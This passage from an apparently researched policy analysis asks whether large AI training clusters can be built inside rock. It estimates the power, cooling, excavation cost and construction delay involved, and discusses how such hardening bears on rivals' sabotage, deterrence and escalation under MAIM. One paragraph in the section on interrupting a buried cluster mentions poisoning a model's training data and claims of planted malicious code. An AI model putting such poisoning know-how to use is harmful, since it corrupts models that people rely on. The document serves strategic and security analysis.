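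| 8 kW racks, 3 m² each | 2.7 kW | 40 MW |
| Huawei Atlas 950, AI cabinets only | 12.8 kW | 192 MW |
| Lefdal, 10.5 MW floor | 13 kW | 197 MW |
| 100 kW racks, 3 m² each | 33 kW | 500 MW |

About 190 megawatts is therefore a better estimate than 500 for modern AI hardware in 15,000 square meters. At that density, a 150-megawatt cluster, enough for 100,000 H100s, needs about 12,000 square meters of machine room.

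A Chinese cluster with the same computing power would be larger. In 16-bit arithmetic, one of Huawei's AI cabinets matches about 31 H100s, so matching 100,000 H100s would take about 3,200 cabinets. They would draw 320 megawatts and need 25,000 square meters.

The gap is wider with the newest American chips. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Narvik Norway* (2026) projects that a surface campus in northern Norway will have 265,000 H100-equivalents on 92 megawatts of server power. Huawei's Horinger campus, which uses older Ascend chips, has 81,000 on 170 megawatts. For the same amount of computing, Horinger needs about six times as much power. Export controls that keep the most efficient chips out of China therefore make it harder for China to bury a given amount of computing.

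### Room for power and cooling equipment

Machine rooms take up only part of the excavated space. Lefdal uses an entire level of the mine for power and network equipment. At Intacture, the two main tunnels total about 28,600 cubic meters, less than half of the 63,000 cubic meters excavated. The rest presumably includes passages, shafts and equipment rooms.

If the whole underground site needs two to three times the area of its machine rooms, the 150-megawatt cluster needs 24,000 to 36,000 square meters. Tencent has already dug tunnels of about that size, although for a different purpose and a much smaller load.

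Backup diesel generators are poorly suited to being underground. They turn roughly 40 percent of their fuel's energy into electricity, so producing 150 megawatts releases about another 225 megawatts as heat, much of it in the exhaust. The engines also need a lot of fresh air. Builders can put them inside the rock, but doing so more than doubles the heat that has to be removed from the mountain during a power cut.

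The shape of a tunnel is a smaller problem. A machine room of 12,000 square meters would be a kilometer long in a tunnel 12 meters wide. Builders could divide it into ten parallel tunnels of 100 meters each, with connecting passages. Xu claims that Huawei's optical links reach more than 200 meters, and other data center links reach farther. Engineers can also dig much wider rooms in good rock, such as the underground sports hall in Gjøvik, Norway, which has a span of 61 meters.

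### Getting the heat out

The amount of air or water that a cluster needs for cooling follows from one equation:

heat flow = mass flow × specific heat × temperature rise

It takes about 1 kilojoule to warm one kilogram of air by 1°C. If the air warms by 15°C as it passes through the racks, each kilogram removes about 15.1 kilojoules of heat, so 100 megawatts of computers need about 6,600 kilograms of air per second (100,000 ÷ 15.1). A cubic meter of air weighs about 1.2 kilograms, so the flow is about 5,500 cubic meters per second.

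Moving that much air through one of Intacture's tunnels, which are 12 meters wide and 7 meters high, would require a wind of about 66 meters per second, twice the minimum for a hurricane. At a more practical 10 meters per second, the site would need seven such tunnels for intake and seven for exhaust. Hendrycks and Khoja's objection would be very strong if the site relied on air cooling alone.

Water can carry the same heat through a much smaller passage than air because its specific heat is about 4.2 kilojoules per kilogram per °C and it is more than 800 times as dense. With a temperature rise of 10°C, removing 100 megawatts of heat takes about 2,400 kilograms of water per second (100,000 ÷ 41.9), or 2.4 cubic meters per second. At 2 meters per second, this flow fits in a pipe about 1.2 meters across, with a second pipe for the return.

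Some parts of an AI server still need air cooling, and Huawei's cabinets use both air and liquid. The air can stay inside the mountain, circulating in the machine room and passing its heat to water. Lefdal cools racks of up to 50 kilowatts this way, and its partners' liquid-cooling systems support up to 300 kilowatts per rack.

A cluster inside rock still needs a way to release its heat. Lefdal uses cold water from a fjord 500 meters deep, which absorbs heat from a separate freshwater loop inside the mine. Twelve heat exchangers of 7.5 megawatts each give one level 90 megawatts of cooling capacity. A river can also absorb the heat. If it carries 500 cubic meters per second, 100 megawatts warms it by only about 0.05°C.

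Sites without a large body of water need the same outdoor cooling equipment as a surface campus. Cooling towers for 100 megawatts would use about 3,500 cubic meters of water a day. Fan-only coolers avoid that water use but have to move thousands of cubic meters of air per second. Intacture uses a closed loop that consumes no water, and about a fifth of the site is above ground.

The rock itself can't replace this equipment. Intacture's rock stays at about 12°C, but a 100-megawatt cluster releases enough heat in one day to warm nearly 200,000 cubic meters of rock by 20°C. Heat also travels less than a meter through rock in a day, so the walls would warm up long before the rock farther away could absorb much heat.

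An underground reservoir would work better, though only for a while. A million cubic meters of cold water could absorb 100 megawatts of heat for almost ten days while warming by 20°C, but the operator would then have to cool the water again. Digging a cavern for it would probably cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

Hendrycks and Khoja are right that heat keeps part of a large data center exposed, even if only its water intakes and outlets, but heat doesn't prevent the chips from being put inside rock.

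### What underground sites abroad are used for

*Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers* (Miller, 2026) reports that Bahnhof, the company behind the Pionen bunker in Stockholm, is converting a Second World War bunker in Gothenburg into a second underground data center. Such projects show that servers can run underground, but most are poor evidence about whether large training clusters could.

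Lefdal is the best evidence because of how much power it supplies. The mine had 10 megawatts of capacity when UBS announced financing for it. By late 2025 customers were using 80 megawatts, according to DCD, which is more than 50 times Lianghekou's load. The halls on two levels are planned to total 200 megawatts, and the company hopes to add another 200 on a level below them.

Lefdal rents space to several customers, in halls of 10 to 15 megawatts each, so this does not mean it has an 80-megawatt training cluster. One tenant is Sigma2, the state company that runs Norway's research supercomputers. Its Olivia machine supports research on climate, health, oceans and AI. Its builder, HPE (2025), calls it the country's most powerful supercomputer, but it has only 304 Nvidia GPUs and drew 219 kilowatts in a benchmark test. Meta's Llama 3 cluster had more than 50 times as many GPUs.

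Intacture has AI hardware too, but on a small scale. Gpi says its cluster can reach about 200 petaflops when running AI models, which is at most the speed of about 200 H100s. The planned uses include scientific research, digital healthcare and cybersecurity.

No one has shown at either site that a single cluster of 100,000 chips can train a model underground. But the physics of training doesn't require a surface building, and Lefdal has already solved cooling at more than half the power of such a cluster. The main gap in the evidence is how well technicians could install and maintain so much tightly connected equipment in tunnels.

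### Estimating the cost of the rock

The cost of burial is roughly the excavated volume times the cost per cubic meter, plus lining, access tunnels and any delay.

Public figures for excavation costs vary widely. NFF's *Publication 1* (2020), from the Norwegian tunneling society, gives $600 per meter ($60 per cubic meter) for a tunnel with a cross-section of 10 square meters and up to $1,200 per meter ($17 per cubic meter) for one of 70 square meters. These prices cover drilling, blasting and removing the rock but not lining the tunnel, and they are probably decades old despite the publication date.

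The University of Trento's *Intacture, the Natural Home of Data* (2024) puts the cost of the whole Intacture project at €50.2 million. Spread over 63,000 cubic meters, that is about €800, or roughly $900, per cubic meter. This includes the cables and cooling system, and possibly the computers, so the excavation alone must have cost much less.

The table applies these figures to the 150-megawatt cluster. The compact case has 84,000 cubic meters of machine room (12,000 square meters, 7 meters high), another 84,000 cubic meters for power and cooling, and a kilometer of access tunnel with a cross-section of 70 square meters. The high case uses Intacture's ratio of 10,500 cubic meters per megawatt and adds 3 kilometers of access tunnel. The middle case is a judgment-based estimate between the two.

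| | Compact | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excavated volume | 240,000 m³ | 500,000 m³ | 1.8 million m³ |
| Cost per cubic meter | $100 | $300 | $900 |
| Excavation | $24 million | $150 million | $1.6 billion |
| Lining at $500 per m² | $37 million | $77 million | Included |
| Total | About $60 million | About $230 million | About $1.6 billion |
| Share of hardware cost | 1% | 5% | 36% |

The lining price is an assumption, and the first two columns apply it to every wall and roof. A tunnel 12 meters wide and 7 meters high has about 0.31 square meters of wall and roof for each cubic meter of volume. NFF's report describes rock as poor when 20 to 30 percent of a tunnel's length needs lining, so full lining is a cautious assumption for a site in good rock.

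Epoch AI estimates that computer hardware costs $30 billion per gigawatt of server power, which comes to $4.5 billion for 150 megawatts. Andersson's slides budget 60 billion Norwegian kroner for two generations of hardware in a 100-megawatt AI data center, or about $3 billion per generation, which is the same price per megawatt.

The high case almost certainly overstates the extra cost, because it includes power and cooling equipment that a surface campus also needs. Epoch AI estimates that everything except the computer hardware costs $14 billion per gigawatt, or $2.1 billion for this cluster, which is more than the high case's total. Intacture's cost per megawatt may be lower because the site is simpler or because it used an existing mine, but it is still evidence that building in rock does not make a data center prohibitively expensive.

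However, the first two columns leave out blast doors, shock-resistant mountings and spare cooling routes, which a government might want in a military site. Bad rock could also raise the price well above $300 per cubic meter. For a purpose-built site, an extra 5 to 10 percent of the hardware cost seems more plausible than 1 percent, although nobody has published accounts for one this large.

Selling the stone can recover some of the cost. *An Unprecedented Land Supply Means in Hong Kong* reports that an underground quarry could pay for itself, or even make a profit, if it also produced concrete and asphalt. A remote site in Sichuan would have fewer customers for its stone. Flat land is scarce in Hong Kong, so it has a strong reason to build underground. The Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Planning and development of underground space in selected places* (2020) describes a plan with 48 areas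 suitable for caverns and lists data centers among the possible uses.

Existing space can be cheaper still. Andersson told Capacity Media that building at Lefdal, where miners had already dug the rooms, costs 40 to 50 percent as much as building above ground. He sells space in the mine, so his claim needs some caution. eeNews Europe's *Mining for Data?* describes corridors up to 16 meters high. A Chinese operator would need a similarly large mine with strong rock, a grid connection and plenty of water nearby.

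### The cost of delay

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that protecting AI projects against sabotage would take time and effort and make them less competitive. For a cluster built inside rock, the added time may matter more than the cost of excavation.

Intacture's builders removed 63,000 cubic meters in about 15 months or less, which is at least 4,200 cubic meters a month. At that minimum rate, the middle case would take ten years. But Intacture was a small project in a working mine, and a larger project could have crews digging in many places at once.

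Tencent's tunnels suggest a much faster pace. If their 30,000 square meters cover two floors in tunnels 15 meters tall, the volume is roughly 225,000 cubic meters. The local government says contractors excavated the tunnels in four months, which would be about 56,000 cubic meters a month. At that pace, the middle case would take nine months. The real pace was slower if some of the space was natural cave.

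Andersson assumes in the budget that there will be two generations of hardware in ten years, so each lasts about five years. Spread over that time, $4.5 billion of hardware costs $75 million a month. Losing nine months of its use to a delay would therefore cost about $675 million, nearly three times the cost of excavation and lining in the middle case. A government that believes it is in a close race might care more about the lost time than the money.

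But if chip supply is the bottleneck, a company could excavate while it waited for chips and lose little computing time. Epoch AI uses a reported rack occupancy of about 76 percent for the development zone around Huawei's Horinger campus, which suggests that chips or customers are scarcer there than buildings.

Using an existing mine could avoid most of the delay. Lefdal says it can build a customer's hall in 9 to 16 months, while Horinger's buildings have taken about two years on average from the start of shell construction to full operation. A rival might get little warning if a government moved computers into an old tunnel instead of digging a new one, although new power lines and cooling equipment could reveal the work.

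### From 150 megawatts to a gigawatt

A gigawatt cluster inside rock would be a different kind of project from anything now operating. Huawei's planned Atlas 950 SuperCluster combines 64 of the 8,192-chip systems and covers 64,000 square meters, not counting space for power, cooling and support systems, according to Notebookcheck. Its AI cabinets would draw about 820 megawatts. Its machine rooms alone would fill more than 5 kilometers of tunnel 12 meters wide.

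Scaled up to a gigawatt, the middle case would require about 3.3 million cubic meters of excavation, costing roughly $1.5 billion with lining. That is still only 5 percent of the hardware cost, because both costs grow with power. Time is a bigger problem. At the pace of Tencent's contractors, the excavation would take about five years, which is as long as a generation of chips stays useful. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest surface sites go from empty land to operation in under two years.

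More tunnel entrances and crews could shorten the work considerably, and Chinese dam builders have excavated larger volumes for single hydropower stations. A state could also open the site in stages, with the first halls running while crews dug the rest. But each additional place where crews dig needs its own access, ventilation and rock removal, so the project would become larger and more visible.

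Cooling water would limit the choice of site. A one-gigawatt cluster would need about 24 cubic meters of water per second if the water warmed by 10°C. Its heat would warm a river carrying 500 cubic meters per second by only half a degree, so a large hydropower site could provide the cooling as well as the electricity. A cluster inside a dry hillside in Inner Mongolia would need large banks of coolers outside, so most of its cooling system would have no rock cover.

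Burial is therefore already practical for tens of megawatts. At 100 to 200 megawatts it looks feasible, and would probably cost 5 to 10 percent as much as the hardware and add a delay of several months to a year or two. Using a suitable existing mine would reduce both. At a gigawatt, the main drawback is the delay. Hendrycks and Khoja's phrase "cannot easily" fairly describes a gigawatt project, but it is too pessimistic for a cluster of 100,000 H100s.

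## How hardening changes the cost of disabling computing

Putting 100,000 H100s inside rock would probably add only 5 to 10 percent to the cost of the hardware. How much protection this gives a government depends on its rival's goal. Rock cover makes a particular set of chips much harder to destroy, but it has less effect on the other problems a rival would have to solve to hold back a country's AI program for years.

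### Four requirements for a lasting attack

The attacker has to identify the right sites, reach them, stop them from computing, and keep the other side from restoring its capacity with surviving, repaired or new equipment.

| Requirement | What the attacker needs | Effect of rock cover |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Knowledge of which sites matter and what they are computing | Small, because power lines and cooling equipment stay visible |
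| Reach | A way past distance, air defenses and guards | Indirect, because it rules out lighter weapons |
| Stop | Destroyed chips, or a cut in what the chips need | Large for destroying chips, small for cutting supplies |
| Prevent reconstitution | Repeated attacks, or attacks on factories and spare equipment | Indirect, because surviving chips give the defender a head start |

Large AI data centers are fairly easy to find. They draw hundreds of megawatts at fixed locations with known addresses, as Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* points out. The article covers *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a paper by researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratories. The paper estimates the power, water use and floor space of eleven frontier sites in the United States and China, and compares such sites to the airfields and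 missile silos on Cold War target lists.

It is much harder to know what a site is computing. A 150-megawatt cluster would look much the same from outside whether it was training a dangerous new model or answering customers' questions. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* describes two possible mistakes. A government could miss the signs that a rival is about to pull ahead, or it could mistake normal activity for a threat and sabotage a harmless project. China will probably try to conceal its strengths as well as its weaknesses, according to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, and this may make both mistakes more likely. Rock cover adds a little to the uncertainty by hiding the racks, but a windowless surface building hides them too.

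Rock cover limits which weapons can destroy a data center. Drones and most cruise missiles cannot destroy chips under tens of meters of granite, so an attacker without penetrating bombs cannot destroy them from the air. An attacker that has such bombs must get large bombers through the air defenses, which is harder than firing missiles from a distance.

### Interrupting a buried cluster

An attacker who can't destroy the chips can still try to stop them, because a buried cluster gets its power, cooling and data from outside. Defenders can reduce this dependence by adding spare connections and storing supplies inside the mountain. A 150-megawatt cluster might need 170 megawatts including cooling. Diesel generators produce about 4 kilowatt-hours per liter, so they would burn about a million liters a day. A month's fuel would fit in a cavern of about 31,000 cubic meters, while the whole site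 might need about half a million. But the generators would still need air, and the site would have to get rid of its heat, so some equipment would remain exposed.

Cutting off a data center's power, cooling or network connection often disables it for less time than destroying its chips. A crew can splice a cable in days, and an operator can sometimes bring in a replacement chiller or generator within weeks. Large transformers are an exception, because manufacturers usually build them to order and delivery can take a year or more. A government that expected an attack could keep spares, and China makes its own transformers.

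The difference in repair time affects how many attacks it takes to keep a cluster stopped. If each attack on its outside equipment stops it for 30 days, keeping it stopped for a year would take about 12 successful attacks, and after the first, the defenders would be expecting more. Destroying the chips might take only one attack. Hardening can therefore force an attacker to strike repeatedly instead of once, although the threat of further attacks may persuade the defender not to make repairs, as may have happened at Fordow.

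An attacker can also interfere with a cluster without using explosives. Help Net Security lists intrusions into the systems that control power and cooling, and disruption of the chip supply. It also cites research on data poisoning, in which an attacker adds harmful examples to a model's training data. The number of examples needed stays nearly constant regardless of the dataset's size. A poisoned cluster keeps computing, but its owner may not be able to trust the resulting model. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, adds that an attacker could merely claim to have planted malicious code. Rock cover doesn't protect against any of these methods, and they leave less evidence of who was responsible than explosives do.

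### A model of strikes on national computing

A 2026 quantitative model estimates how much strikes on AI computing would delay the United States or China in reaching superintelligence. The modeler first chose how much "effective compute" a country would need to train a given AI model. This measure counts better software as well as more chips. If a new method gets the same result with half the calculations, the same chips provide twice as much effective compute.

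The baseline combines a published forecast of global computing growth with Epoch AI's data on clusters and large data centers. It also uses the AI Futures Project forecasting group's model of software progress, in which researchers with more computing power improve their methods faster. The modeler then removed some of a country's computing and measured how much later the country reached the threshold.

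The modeler starts China with about 14 percent of the world's AI computing and cuts this to 9 percent by the time of the strike, assuming that the United States would partly close off legal imports, smuggling and remote access to chips abroad. These shares look reasonable, since China's reported total for the end of 2025 is about 11 percent of Epoch AI's worldwide estimate.

| Scenario | What the attacker destroys | Modeled effect |
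|---|---|---|
| Minimal, data centers | 50 to 90 percent of existing computing, once | Very little delay |
| Minimal, supply chain | Leading chip factories and packaging plants | Peak delay nearly ten times as long, but a weak effect late in the race |
| Medium | Data centers and supply chain together | Similar peak, but the strikes stay effective for longer |
| Maximal | As above, then 90 percent of new computing every month | Much longer delay |

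Simple arithmetic helps explain the first result. Suppose a country doubles its computing every year and loses 90 percent of it today. Most of the chips it plans to have in two years do not exist yet, so they are not lost. If new chips keep arriving on the original schedule, the country will have 55 percent of its planned total after one year and 78 percent after two. It will reach the first-year total a little over six months late and the second-year total three or four months late.

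Attacks on factories cause longer delays, but only if they come early, because by the time there is strong evidence that a rival is close to superintelligence, it may already have installed most of the chips it needs. The modeler estimated that large attacks generally cause delays of one to five years, but no scenario produced a delay of more than three years if the attack came in the final year before superintelligence. A country willing to keep racing would eventually reach superintelligence despite the delay.

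To cause even a temporary delay, an attacker would have to hit several dozen targets across the clusters and their supply chain, and might have to hit several buildings at each. This estimate is consistent with the 42 Chinese clusters of at least 10,000 chips at the end of 2025. The modeler considered such an attack enormously difficult against another nuclear power, and close to infeasible for China against the United States.

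The defender can also pool the computing that survives. In the pooling scenario, the government gives nine-tenths of it, and of everything built later, to the leading AI company, which uses its whole share for research. This nearly cancels the effect of the medium strike. After an attack on the supply chain alone, the leading company could end up with more computing than it would have had without the attack.

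These results depend on uncertain forecasts, especially of how much AI will speed up its own development, and on the assumption that the defender keeps building on schedule. The modeler acknowledged that private investors and insurers might abandon data centers that had become targets, in which case the government would have to pay. If it didn't, the delay could be much longer.

The model does not include hardening as an input. The modeler varied four things: the share of computing destroyed, whether the attack includes the supply chain, whether it continues, and whether the defender pools its surviving computing. The share destroyed does not depend on how well any site is protected, so the model can't be used to estimate how many more weapons it would take to destroy a buried cluster. But the heaviest initial strike leaves 10 percent of a country's computing intact, and a hardened reserve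 of that size would have the same effect. Hardening otherwise appears only as a response to attack, because the modeler expects an attacked country to move its main projects into hardened military sites.

### What a hardened tenth is worth

To show when a hardened reserve matters, the table compares how two hypothetical countries recover from an attack. Each starts with 100 units of computing. One loses all of them, and the other keeps 10 that are hardened. A unit-year is one unit running for one year.

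| | New computing per year | No reserve | Reserve of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to full recovery | 100 units | 12 months | 10.8 months |
| Capacity after one year | 100 units | 100 | 110 |
| Work done in the first year | 100 units | 50 unit-years | 60 unit-years |
| Time to full recovery | 10 units | 10 years | 9 years |
| Capacity after one year | 10 units | 10 | 20 |
| Work done in the first year | 10 units | 5 unit-years | 15 unit-years |

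If the country can add 100 units a year, the reserve saves it only about five weeks of rebuilding. If it can add only 10, the reserve makes up half of its computing after one year and triples the work it can do during that year. A hardened reserve is therefore most useful when the attacker has also hit the chip factories or cut off imports. A country with a strong supply of chips could do nearly as well by leaving everything on the surface and replacing what it loses.

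If China's reported totals are comparable, in the first half of 2026 it was adding computing capacity at an annual rate of about 54% of what it already had. At that pace, hardening a tenth of its computing would shorten full recovery from about 22 months to 20. But an enemy able to destroy the other nine-tenths would probably also attack China's chip supply, so the second half of the table may be closer to what would happen in a real war.

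Pooling makes a small reserve more useful. Suppose the country's leading developer had 20 units before the attack and used 37 percent of them to serve customers, the share the 2026 model assumes, leaving 12.6 for research. If the government gives that developer nine of the 10 hardened units, all for research, its research can continue at about 70 percent of its earlier level. Everyone else in the country would have almost no computing, so the policy would be very costly for the economy.

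The example assumes that the attacker strikes only once, and it leaves out many other factors. New capacity normally grows each year, and the defender may have chips in warehouses or under repair. The reserve cannot run without power and cooling, which the same attack might cut. Ten units in one linked cluster can train a much larger model than ten units scattered among small tunnels.

A tenth of China's capacity in June 2026 would be about 218,000 H100s, which would draw roughly 330 megawatts. The same capacity would draw about 700 megawatts with Huawei's current chips. Housing it would take several large underground projects, and the confirmed AI computing in known tunnels is less than a thousandth of the national total. A cheaper way to prepare for reconstitution would be to store spare chips under rock, since idle chips need almost no power or cooling. However, they would go out of date,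 and few developers would want to leave them unused for years.

### Protecting model weights

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers it learns in training. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up two terabytes, so a government could keep copies in several small vaults without building an underground data hall. Those copies would survive the loss of the cluster that trained the model.

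The government would also need computers to run the model, though not many. At 8 bits per parameter, the same model takes up one terabyte. Sixteen H100s draw about 24 kilowatts and have 1.28 terabytes of memory, enough to run one copy for a modest number of users. A center the size of Lianghekou could probably run dozens of copies. A site too small to matter for training could therefore keep a government's best model available during a war, for uses such as intelligence analysis or cyber defense.

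Theft is a different problem from bombing, and extra copies make it worse because a spy could steal any of them. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes small, purpose-built facilities for running trained models where even the most capable governments could not steal or alter them. RAND is an American research organization that does much of its work for the US government. The proposed design divides the system into separate compartments and connects them with data diodes, devices that let information pass in only one direction. It also uses mathematical proofs to check that critical components behave as intended.

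Such a center would be inconvenient to use because it would have few outside connections and fixed software, and few people could enter. RAND therefore recommends it mainly for national security and emergency response. The proposal deals with theft and tampering, not bombs, so the center could still be in an ordinary building. A government also worried about bombs could build one inside rock at fairly low cost because it would be small.

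### Hardening as a warning sign

Protecting a training cluster is much more controversial. Under MAIM, each side's AI projects have to stay vulnerable to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to harden AI development in ways that rivals could see as "a drastic escalation". They think that if a state hardens its project while refusing requests for transparency and negotiation, its rivals will have ample confirmation of hostile intent and could justifiably consider stronger measures.

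They see one advantage if a rival hardens its computing, because the effort would slow the rival's research. But they warn that a secretive race with heavy hardening would bring panic and uncontrolled escalation.

Their argument depends on the belief that fully automated AI research could lead to superintelligence and turn a small lead into an overwhelming one within months or years, and that the winner might be able to defeat its rivals' nuclear forces. On this view, a country that builds a bunker around a training cluster is protecting a weapon that could end its rivals' independence.

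Critics of MAIM doubt that the threat of sabotage would work. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue that a state would lose about as much by stopping an AI program voluntarily as by having it destroyed. If so, the threat gives it little reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a series of mild but escalating attacks could push the state toward safer methods even if it continued the program.

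Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, adds that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. The 2026 model has only several dozen targets, and the right number depends on how much of the computing and supply chain the attacker needs to destroy. He also points out that nobody has defined when a state should attack. Each side would watch the other with near paranoia, and either could start a war by mistake.

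Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is less skeptical. He considers a case where the United States leads and China sabotages it, and notes that the roles could be reversed. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that its sabotage would delay American AI by at least six months, and if that happened, a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25 percent. He lists hardened underground data centers among the reasons the United States might not back down, because the leading country could keep developing AI inside them. If protected sites cut the chance of backing down to 40 percent, the overall chance would fall to about 17 percent.

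### The case for protected sites

Mazarr's alternative to MAIM would make a first strike look pointless. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI programs, and each would hide, disperse, harden and duplicate parts of its own. A state confident it could survive an attack would feel less pressure to attack first. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly proposes making the American AI ecosystem more resilient, drawing on measures that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

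In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), RAND political scientist Karl Mueller describes three ways a state can prevent an attack: make it unlikely to succeed, threaten to punish the attacker, or offer rewards for peace. He places hardening in the first group. Unlike punishment, hardening such as a blast door works against covert sabotage even when the state doesn't know who the attacker is.

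Both RAND proposals are modeled on the Cold War, when submarines and hardened silos kept either side from destroying the other's nuclear forces in one strike. The comparison is only partly useful because a protected data center, unlike a protected missile, can't punish an attacker and can only reduce what the attacker gains. Protecting missiles also left both sides about as safe as before, but protecting an AI project would make a rival less safe if the project could produce the overwhelming advantage that Hendrycks and Khoja fear.

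A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the difference clearer. In a nuclear standoff, a first strike is worthwhile only if the value of success exceeds

(I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ π

Here I is the cost of the attempt, D is the damage from retaliation and π is the chance that the strike succeeds. If I is 1 and D is 10, protecting the missiles well enough to cut the chance of success from 90 to 50 percent raises the threshold for an attack from 2.2 to 12.

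The formula assumes that a successful strike prevents retaliation because it destroys the other side's missiles. A strike on a data center would leave those missiles untouched, so the attacker would risk retaliation even if it succeeded. If retaliation is certain, the threshold becomes (I + D) ÷ π, and the same cut in the chance of success nearly doubles it, from about 12 to 22. Hardening still discourages an attack on computing, but the defender's nuclear weapons already provide much of the deterrence.

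The paper's main point is that an AI race could be less stable than a nuclear one. Nuclear powers can survive by waiting, but a state that expects its rival to dominate it permanently may think it has little to lose by attacking, so the usual deterrents have less effect.

The effect of protected sites on stability therefore depends on what governments believe about the AI inside them. In the same RAND collection, James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI is unlikely to enable a reliable first strike on a well-prepared nuclear power, because the defender has too many countermeasures, such as decoys and alternative delivery systems. Mazarr expects progress to come in many uneven steps, with no single moment at which one country gains control. Leaders who agree with Fearon and Mazarr would see a rival's underground cluster as a minor problem, while those who agree with Hendrycks and Khoja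 would see it as an emergency. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to use force in a crisis.

### Earlier and heavier attacks

Even if finished sites discourage attacks, the construction period could be dangerous. In the example above, the threshold is about 12 before the cluster moves into rock and 22 afterward. A rival that values stopping the project at 15 would therefore have reason to attack before the move but not after it. A year or two of digging would give the rival time to decide.

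Israel faced a choice like this over Fordow. In 2011 and 2012 its defense minister, Ehud Barak, argued for acting soon, warning that Iran was about to enter a "zone of immunity", in which its nuclear program would be too well protected for an Israeli attack to stop it. Israel did not attack then, and Fordow operated for more than a decade before American bombers struck it. The case shows that expecting to lose the option of attacking creates pressure to attack soon, but that governments can resist this pressure for years.

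Protection can also lead to heavier weapons, such as the GBU-57. Delaney's list of possible attacks on AI programs escalates from cyberattacks and covert sabotage to missile strikes and then nuclear weapons. An attacker that can't destroy a cluster with ordinary missiles might move up this list or turn to more exposed targets, such as a power grid that also supplies cities. Either choice would harm more people and give the defender more reason to retaliate.

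But hardening could also make a cyberattack the obvious choice, if bombs are unlikely to work and the site's computer security is ordinary. For this reason, Delaney suggests that people who favor MAIM should want AI companies to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what they are doing and have a less violent way to interfere. RAND's secure centers are designed to that highest level. No country can fully satisfy both RAND's researchers, who want to stop foreign governments from stealing American models, and supporters of MAIM, who want to leave those governments some access.

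The danger to China is probably still small. Rendall and colleagues don't think the country is set on racing to superintelligence yet, and *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, describes artificial general intelligence as a growing priority in Beijing but not the central goal it is in Silicon Valley. American policy is also unsettled. CNAS recommends that officials rehearse how and when Washington might step in to block a Chinese system of this kind, which suggests they haven't yet agreed on an answer. A 300-megawatt cluster in a mountain might cause alarm, though a 1.4-megawatt center like Lianghekou is unlikely to.

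A government could protect a site with less alarm to rivals by hardening it openly. Mazarr recommends both hardening and hiding, but the two affect a rival differently. A publicly known cluster inside rock is hard to destroy and fairly easy to watch, especially if inspectors can check what it is used for. If the cluster is hidden, the rival has to guess, which makes both of the mistakes that AI Frontiers describes more likely. Secrecy adds some protection, but a cluster under enough rock needs it less.
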